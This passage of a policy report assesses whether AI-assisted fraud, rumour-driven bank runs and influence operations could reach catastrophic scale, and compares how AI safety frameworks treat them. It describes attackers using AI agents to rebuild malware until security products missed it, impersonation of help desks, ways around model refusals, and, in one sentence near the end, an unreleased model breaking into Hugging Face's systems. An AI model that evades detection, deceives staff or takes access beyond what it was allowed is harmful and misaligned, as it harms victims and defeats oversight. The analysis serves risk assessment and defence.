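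On these numbers, AI-added fraud probably falls well short of severe harm in a single year, but is close enough that an assessor can't ignore it. The middle estimate would have to grow tenfold to reach that level. This would take almost ten years at 27% a year, the recent growth rate of losses reported to the FBI. If the AI-added part doubled every year, it would take just over three years.

The amount stolen is also an imperfect measure of economic damage. The thief gains what the victim loses, so an economist might count only the surrounding costs, such as security spending and lost trade. But the amount stolen leaves out suicides among victims and violence against trafficked workers, which fall under the other half of OpenAI's definition.

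### What a single large event would require

| Route | Steps that must all succeed | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception into important systems | Someone with access believes the lie. The access leads to systems that matter. The intruder stays hidden long enough. The damage spreads widely or is hard to repair. | Sign-in checks that a caller can't talk past, separated networks, monitoring, backups |
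| Financial panic | A rumour reaches people with money at risk. They believe it. They withdraw faster than the bank can raise cash. The run spreads to other banks. | Deposit insurance, quick and credible denials, emergency lending by the central bank |
| Election or crisis | A falsehood reaches voters or leaders at a decisive moment. They believe it. They act before anyone corrects it. Their action does severe harm. | Independent reporting, official channels for checking, rules that allow time to think |

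If an attack has four steps and each succeeds one time in five, a single attempt has a 1 in 625 chance of success. AI makes it easy to try many times, and 1,000 attempts would have about an 80% chance of at least one success if their outcomes were independent. Repeating an attack may not help much if the same defence can stop every attempt. For example, a deposit guarantee that calms savers after one rumour will probably calm them after the next.

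### Deception as the way into important systems

The espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose automated phishing was described earlier, provides good evidence for the early steps. The company says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a team of Russian state hackers. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

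The group used AI at every stage. AI compiled lists of targets, ran parts of the intrusions under the hackers' direction and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The group got in mainly through a form of phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. It used a platform for this phishing to take mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

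In these intrusions, deception gave the hackers access to valuable systems, but they copied information rather than destroying anything. Anthropic gives no estimate of the damage. Stolen plans for military drones could lead to deaths in Ukraine, though outsiders have no way to count them.

It is also unclear how much AI added. US officials blame the same Russian intelligence service for the SolarWinds breach of 2020, which reached at least nine federal agencies before any useful chatbot existed. AI seems to have made a very capable team faster. It would be a larger change if weaker groups could reach the same systems, and Anthropic argues that this is already happening. It describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took sign-in tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about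 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

One break-in at a supplier can therefore lead to hundreds of others. Attackers can also make that first break-in without deception. Another ShinyHunters affiliate obtained most of its credentials by automatically searching apps and stolen code accounts for passwords and keys.

The April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) gives a better idea of the cost. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament that the attackers got in through a "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user, according to the Irish Examiner's *M&S says April cyberattack caused by 'sophisticated impersonation' of third-party*. Press reports at the time described a trick on an IT help desk, in which a caller poses as a locked-out user and asks staff to reset the password. Norman's reported testimony doesn't confirm that detail.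 The Grocer reports that he said an attacker needs to be lucky only once among some 50,000 people.

M&S noticed the intruders two days after they entered, too late to prevent a seven-week halt to online clothing orders. Sharecast News' *M&S profits slump 25% after cyber attack hits sales* (2026) reports an estimated £300 million in lost operating profit. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) list another £131.3 million in incident-related costs and £100 million in insurance payouts. The payouts moved part of the loss to insurers but did not reduce the total.

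If the lost profit and the other costs don't overlap, they total about £430 million, or about $560 million at $1.30 to the pound. Roughly 360 attacks of that size would add up to $200 billion. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI, so the case works best as a baseline for what impersonation could already do. A model that clones voices and researches employees could let more gangs attempt such attacks.

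The costliest cyberattack to date, the NotPetya malware of 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. It spread around the world from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. To be catastrophic, an attack that began with deception would have to do 20 times as much damage, probably by disabling a supplier that thousands of organisations depend on, or by disrupting power or hospitals for long enough to kill people. Of the three routes, this one has the best evidence for its early steps. But its last step depends mostly on hacking and on how quickly the victims can restore their systems.

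### A rumour and a bank run

Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours in March 2023, while alarm about the bank spread on Twitter. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so even a sound one can fail if enough customers withdraw their money at once. In principle, a false rumour that a bank is failing could therefore cause it to fail.

In a British study, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 people AI-generated rumours about banks to test their first reactions. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. The study estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

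That estimate is almost certainly far too high. The researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would prompt at least 405 people to act, which assumes that someone scrolling past an advert responds like a survey respondent who has just read it. The eight-week chatbot trial suggests that passing exposure can have a much weaker effect. The projection also assumes that people would do what they said they would.

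Evidence from real bank runs points to large depositors. The FDIC (2026), the US deposit insurer, examined transactions at SVB, Signature Bank and First Republic, which all failed in spring 2023, and found that customers whose deposits were fully insured generally did not run. Banking Dive reports that 65% to 74% of the largest depositors did. At SVB, that group had at least $49 million each, and 94% of all deposits were uninsured. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) identified 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023 and also attributed the runs to large institutions rather than many small savers.

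A rumour aimed at ordinary savers would therefore mostly reach people with little reason to withdraw their money. An attacker would do better to convince a few hundred finance directors. Doing so would look more like spear phishing than an influence campaign. But finance directors can phone the bank or study its accounts, either of which could expose a false rumour.

How much social media contributed is still in dispute. Cookson (2024) found that banks with more exposure on Twitter before the crisis later had larger stock losses and deposit outflows. He told Kiplinger (*Did Tweets Help Crash Silicon Valley Bank?*) that the effect was mostly confined to banks whose deposits were already at risk. PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has since challenged the social media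 explanation of SVB's collapse. Both positions are compatible with rumours speeding up a run on a weak bank, but neither gives much reason to think rumours could bring down a strong one.

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated how a run might spread from one bank to another. They used an LLM to play 50 depositors at each of three banks, modelled on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank. In each round, the depositors saw their bank's finances, the previous round's withdrawals and their contacts' posts. Each depositor then chose whether to withdraw and could also write a post.

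With settings based on Twitter activity in March 2023, First Republic failed in 17 of 20 runs and the regional bank in none. Rajan and Ruaño report a tipping point for First Republic when the spillover rate, which represents how readily news of SVB's trouble reaches First Republic's depositors, passes about 0.10. But with no spillover and the other settings unchanged, it still failed in 13 of 20 runs. Chance could explain the difference between 13 and 17, so the evidence for the tipping point is weak. Customers with accounts at both banks mattered more, since First Republic failed in only 5% of runs without them.

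The simulated savers also panicked too easily. In the simulation, 34.5% of insured depositors withdrew their money, whereas most real ones left theirs in the bank. The simulated SVB really was in trouble, so the experiment can't show whether an AI-written lie could start a run on a healthy bank.

Banks can respond to a rumour. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, another simulation with LLM depositors, exposed them to a viral panic post and tested different replies from the bank. Direct, personal messages with strong reassurances substantially reduced the depositors' intention to withdraw. Real customers might be warier, especially if scammers had taught them to distrust messages from their bank.

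Deposit insurance has limits too. Regulators extended full coverage to all deposits at two of the failed banks, yet outflows continued, according to Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. Insurance also can't reassure people who fear the government rather than the bank. Meduza's *Russians are pulling cash out of banks* describes withdrawals in August 2026 amid rumours that deposits would be frozen.

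Software that moves deposits for its owner could remove some of the delay that now protects banks. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*). If many agents ran on similar models, one false story might trigger them all at once. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and customers' inertia as reasons not to expect such runs soon.

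Even a successful bank run might not cause severe harm. Withdrawn deposits usually move to another bank, so the $42 billion that left SVB was not a $42 billion loss. According to early official estimates, the three bank failures cost the deposit insurance fund about $35 billion. Damage in the hundreds of billions would require a wider banking crisis, which would probably happen only if many banks were already weak. A rumour might then determine when the crisis began, but the banks' weakness would cause most of the damage.

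### Elections and crises

An influence campaign needs a close race and a large audience to reverse an election, and most covert campaigns have reached few real people. A false video released just before voting would leave little time for correction, but it would still have to change enough votes in the right places. Recounts and paper ballots offer no protection against such deception because they only verify how people voted.

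The final step is especially hard to assess. OpenAI's definition covers deaths, injuries and economic damage, so an election won by deception would not meet it on its own. It would if the winner then started a war or wrecked the economy, but other people and events would also have contributed to the harm. An assessor can reasonably consider the loss of a fair election very serious without inventing a dollar value for it.

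A false story could cause a crisis with a much smaller audience. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister believed a short fabricated news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and nothing further happened.

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. US shares lost about $136 billion in value and recovered within minutes. One sentence was enough to move the market because the public already trusted the account.

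Neither case involved AI, and in both a quick denial prevented lasting harm. AI could add supporting evidence, such as a video, a recording of an official and dozens of apparent witnesses, so that people take longer to believe a denial. That delay is dangerous when a leader must decide within minutes and has no independent source of information. Governments can reduce the danger by keeping direct lines to their rivals and requiring confirmation from satellites, radar or their own staff before they act. No published case shows an AI-made falsehood getting past such checks, but there have been few real tests.

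### Whether losses have a ceiling

There is a plausible argument that fraud can't grow into a catastrophe. A scammer can take only what a victim owns or can borrow. Banks limit and delay large payments, and a gang that targets more people leaves more evidence for investigators.

A victim's wealth limits each loss but hardly limits the total. At Gallup's average loss of $4,371, taking another $200 billion a year from Americans would require about 46 million more victims, or roughly one adult in six. American households have many times that much to lose, so the more important limits are that banks would block more payments and people would become harder to fool long before a sixth of adults had lost money. British banks' response to the reimbursement rules suggests that institutions tighten their controls when they have to cover losses.

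However, many of these controls could fail together because they assume that voices, faces and documents are hard to fake. A bank may confirm a payment by telephone, a help desk may recognise an employee's voice, and a company may verify a new customer by video and a photographed passport.

If a fraud must pass four checks that each stop 90% of attempts, and the checks fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. If all four rely on recognising the same person, a fake that passes one will probably pass the others, and nearly one attempt in ten could get through. In the Arup fraud, for instance, the same criminals produced both the suspicious message and the video call that seemed to confirm it.

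This is a strong objection to counting several weak identity checks as separate defences, but it is less convincing as a forecast of general collapse. Payment delays, spending limits and backups still work when nobody can tell a cloned voice from a real one. Organisations can also call back on a known number or require a physical security key. Listeners were already mistaking cloned voices for the real person in 2025, and institutions have not all failed since. This is modest evidence that they can adapt as fakes improve.

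Better proof of identity would still leave a gap, because a security key can prove who is approving a request but not that the person understands what they are approving. In the Russian group's email attacks, the sign-in process was genuine, just as the customer is genuine in an authorised push payment scam.

An assessor can test for joint failure without waiting for an attack. A bank, hospital or power company could assume for one day that any voice, face or document may be fake, then list everything an impostor could still persuade its staff to do. The most worrying items would be those nobody could reverse the next morning, and those that would work at hundreds of other organisations on the same day.

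## Deciding how much weight safety frameworks should give these harms

AI companies decide which models to release and with what safeguards. Most of the leading companies set out their rules for these decisions in a safety framework, which lists the capabilities they consider most dangerous, how they test for each one, and what they must do when a model reaches a certain level of capability. If the framework leaves out a kind of misuse, the company's investigators can still look for it, but no test result would require the company to hold a model back because of it.

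### Where fraud and influence fit now

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. The framework counted tests of deception and social engineering as part of persuasion, and defined four levels of risk.

| Level | What the model can do | Danger, according to OpenAI | Release allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
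| Low | Match a low-quality article | Negligible | Yes |
| Medium | Match typical human writing or conversation | Helps biased journalism, ordinary scams and spear phishing | Yes |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | No |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | Could help control states and extract secrets | No |

The last column applies to a model's score after safeguards. OpenAI compared the medium level to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", which is roughly what a scam gang wants, but it was willing to release models at that level. The 2023 framework therefore listed fraud but did not make it a reason to withhold a model. OpenAI later dropped the category, which removed a barrier against mass political manipulation but changed nothing for fraud except that models no longer received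 a score.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in version 2, published in April 2025, and did not place it among the new "research categories", which are for dangers that need more study. Social engineering now appears only in the definition of one of those categories. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including deceiving people when the attack requires it.

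In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from.

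OpenAI addressed manipulation again a year later in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI set three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.

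Some fraud might fall under another of the four risks, loss of control, which includes autonomous actions by a model that would be theft or extortion if a person took them. Fraud that a model committed without human direction might therefore count, but fraud by a gang using the same model as a tool probably would not.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, published in September 2025, and kept it in version 3.1. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts while interacting with people, in a way likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A huge romance-baiting operation could meet this definition because its victims talk to the model, but a batch of phishing emails or a fake newspaper probably could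 not.

Google gives no figure for "substantially". Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of four risk domains, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. In DeepMind's experiments, the same model was clearly better than written cards at getting people to switch investment funds, so the threshold must require either a much larger effect or a different kind of evidence.

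xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, next to weapons and hacking. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, has no threshold for either manipulation or fraud. Anthropic bans both in its usage policy and relies on its investigators to find them.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that an earlier draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, and that some Members of the European Parliament objected. The final code covers persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, which is wider than OpenAI's political examples. It could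 arguably include a deepfake call to a bank's finance director, but not one pensioner's loss to a fake police officer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers scams and fraud separately from influence and manipulation. But it is a review, so it places no duties on companies.

| Document | Influence and manipulation | Ordinary fraud |
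|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Could block a release | Named, but at a level that allowed release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Outside the framework | Only as a step in an autonomous attack |
| OpenAI, 2026 | On the list, without tiers | Not named |
| Google, 2026 | Exploratory threshold | Only if severe in scale and conducted through conversation with the model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No threshold | No threshold |
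| EU code, 2025 | Signatories must assess it | Only if aimed at large populations or important decision-makers |
| International report, 2026 | Reviews the evidence | Reviews the evidence |

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The company says persuasion does not fit these criteria but does not say which ones it fails. Fraud and influence operations fail different criteria, so it helps to consider them separately.

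A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. Fraud has at least two such paths, through many small losses or through one deception that opens an important system. The case for fraud is weakest on whether it needs frontier AI. If medium-sized open models can already run romance scams cheaply, as Francis and colleagues found, holding back the best model would not remove that ability. Influence operations have a path through a stolen election or a crisis, but it depends on an audience that the model usually can't supply.

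To meet the measurable criterion, a test must closely track the potential for severe harm. An anonymous safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and the evidence mostly supports this. Click rates measure only one stage of a fraud, and shifts in opinion poorly predict what people do. DeepMind has shown that a company can run serious tests, but its studies needed thousands of participants, which would be hard to repeat for every new model.

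Automated tests are cheaper, but many of them don't measure how skilled a model is at persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics. In tests from August 2025, even the most cautious model had tried in about a quarter of cases. The drop in willingness is good news, but an attacker can sometimes get around a refusal. OpenAI therefore tests dangerous capabilities on versions of its models that hardly ever refuse. The rate of attempts by such a version would reveal little about its skill.

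Still, it would be unfair to demand much better measurements of fraud than of biology. OpenAI's biological tests measure whether a model can supply useful information about five stages of making a weapon. As the laboratory trial with novices showed, good information doesn't always lead to a finished product. A week-long trial in which a model tries to win a stranger's trust is arguably closer to real fraud than those tests are to making a weapon.

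Severity is the hardest criterion for influence operations to meet, because a stolen election doesn't count as severe harm on its own. Fraud could meet it if a year's losses count as one harm. OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model, and the high estimate of the losses AI adds worldwide in a year is above the economic threshold.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a far lower bar, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An impersonation attack twice as costly as the one on Marks & Spencer would exceed that. But the words "single incident" probably exclude the combined losses from thousands of separate scams, so ordinary fraud would still not qualify.

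A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Fraud has a good claim to be net new, because a gang in 2021 could not have bought long, fluent conversations so cheaply. That claim depends on the words about scale and cost, since scam compounds already existed. But almost any labour-saving tool would meet the cost criterion. Influence operations have a weaker claim unless AI swarms start to win real audiences, because so far AI has mostly made their articles cheaper to produce.

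A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it at once or if no feasible measure could put it right. Each victim of fraud feels the loss quickly and seldom gets the money back from the thief, but the total builds up slowly enough for banks and regulators to respond. So fraud as a whole probably doesn't meet the criterion, while a deception that shuts down a hospital would. The effect of swaying an election is hard to reverse, because the winner stays in office even if opinions drift back within months.

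On balance, OpenAI had a reasonable case for not tracking fraud or influence as it tracks biological weapons. It had a much weaker case for leaving persuasion out of the research categories, which exist for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for tracking. In 2026, the company described harmful manipulation as an exploratory area that needs further research, a description that would fit a research category almost word for word.

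### Three meanings of "underweighted"

People who complain that safety frameworks give too little weight to these harms may mean that companies neglect the worst case, the total expected harm, or the early evidence that fraud and influence operations provide about other digital attacks. These complaints call for different remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, makes the best-known argument about the worst case. He accepts that OpenAI can deal with ordinary persuasion elsewhere, but he worries about the old critical level, a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He argues that society could not respond to such a model in the usual way, because the model could talk people out of responding. If so, the harm might be impossible to remedy even though it started slowly, and the last of OpenAI's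 criteria would exclude the kind of danger it should cover. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, also told Goldman and Kahn that downgrading deception was a mistake as models grew more persuasive.

In OpenAI's reply, its researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That doesn't answer Mowshowitz, because his scenario is a catastrophe. A better reply is that no experiment has found anything close to that scenario. Even the AI that beat elite debaters changed opinions only modestly.

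This evidence suggests that current models are far from the critical level, but a framework is supposed to detect dangers before they arrive. Mowshowitz therefore makes a good case for testing models regularly and publishing the level that would trigger a response. His argument is a weak reason to delay any current model, and it has almost nothing to do with ordinary fraud.

The complaint about total harm starts from the losses people are suffering now. Suppose AI-assisted weapons brought a 1% chance each year of a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected loss would be $2 billion a year, a tenth of the middle estimate of what AI adds to fraud worldwide. If the catastrophe were instead a $10 trillion pandemic, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, five times the fraud estimate. The catastrophe figures are invented, but they show that a ranking by expected harm depends mainly on how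 bad the rare disaster would be, which nobody knows well.

Measuring harm in money also leaves out who gets hurt. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, objected that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people in authoritarian states. This is a serious point about harm to particular people, but it is weaker as an argument about a framework for catastrophes, unless companies do little about such harm elsewhere.

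AI companies may well do a good deal about these harms outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ban scammers and publish some of the cases. A framework is also a poor tool for reducing everyday fraud. Its strongest measure is to withhold a model, which would deprive millions of honest users of it but only inconvenience gangs, who mostly want translations and could use another tool.

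Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave Goldman and Kahn the best reason not to stop there, warning of a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them. Outsiders can compare a published test with a published threshold when a danger is in the framework, but they see only the cases a company chooses to describe when it is left to internal investigators. Nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether they spend enough on fighting fraud, so the complaint about total harm is best treated as an argument for more disclosure.

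The argument about early evidence has had less attention, though it follows from what makes these attacks unusual. A scam shows what a model can do by itself against people who haven't agreed to take part. Talking a help desk into resetting a password takes some of the same skills Claude showed in running the dating-app personas. OpenAI accepts at least part of this connection by including social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy.

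The first of two good objections is that a fraudster can fail many times and still succeed, whereas an intruder trying to break into a particular power company may get only a few tries before its staff become suspicious. A model's success at scams might therefore be a poor guide to how it would do against a well-defended target.

The other objection is that companies have found dangerous hacking ability without using fraud data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model to meet the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI established this through evaluations, and an analyst who waited for scam reports to reveal it would have learned too late.

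But tests of software flaws don't show whether a model can also deceive the people who run the software. Fraud is the best available source of evidence on that, and companies' fraud investigators already collect it. Of the three complaints, this one has the strongest support, and addressing it would take little effort. Companies would only have to pass what their fraud investigators learn to the people who assess hacking, which they could do without treating fraud as a catastrophe.

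### Choosing a response

An assessor can recommend a threshold, ask for monitoring, or leave the harm to usage policies and fraud law. The choice should depend on whether withholding or restricting a model would prevent the harm, which is a separate question from how severe it is.

A threshold makes sense when a new model can do something that attackers can't already get elsewhere. OpenAI and Google allow for this by considering what rival models can do and how well their makers protect them. To set a threshold for fraud, a company could run a trial of at least a week in which the model, a freely available model and trained people each try to win volunteers' trust and then make the same harmless request. All three should write at human length and speed, so that the result applies to a scammer posing as a person.

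Suppose the threshold is a doubling of compliance, from 20% with the better of the two existing options to 40% with the new model. About 80 volunteers per group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large. The study would be bigger than the romance-baiting trial but much smaller than DeepMind's. If the new model did no better than the free one, restricting it would protect very few people.

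Reaching the threshold does not have to block a release. Google has a lower threshold, called a tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe, and applies proportionate safeguards at that level. It has one for weapons but not for manipulation, though it says it may add others. A tracked level for fraud would let a framework cover scams without treating them as catastrophic. The safeguards could include checks on customers who run many personas, or limits on resellers, rather than a ban on friendly conversation.

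Monitoring suits harms that build up through repeated use. OpenAI prefers it for influence operations, which is sensible because testing before release can't show whether a campaign will find an audience. But monitoring detects fraud only after somebody has become a target, and it doesn't work once people have downloaded a model, because the company can't see how they use it or cut off their access. Testing therefore matters much more before an open-weight release.

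Monitoring also needs a trigger, or a company can watch misuse grow for years without having to do anything. Each quarter, the company could take a random sample of the accounts it banned for fraud and record what share had used a model to hold whole conversations without human help. If that share doubled within a year, the company would have to repeat its trials and review its safeguards. For influence operations, the trigger could be a rise in the number of independent accounts that repeat a campaign's claims. Companies would have to set these thresholds before they saw the results.

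Most fraud is probably best handled through existing rules. A gang that uses a chatbot to polish its English is already breaking the law. A company can ban the gang under its usage policies but can't stop it from moving to a different model. The British reimbursement rules seem to have reduced quick scams without any change to a model, which suggests that such rules can work better. Victims in countries without them would gain more from similar rules than from another provision in a safety framework.

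Social engineering that forms part of a serious intrusion belongs under the cybersecurity thresholds that companies already have. To test for it, companies could have a model telephone the help desk or write to staff at organisations that have agreed to take part, with a person ready to stop the exercise. Tests on software alone can't distinguish a model that needs a human to do the talking from a more dangerous one that can do both the talking and the hacking.

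OpenAI could make this change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to build the new version around monitoring, alignment and security, and mentions neither persuasion nor fraud. Adding deception of staff to the cybersecurity tests would fit those plans without reopening the debate over whether persuasion deserves its own category.
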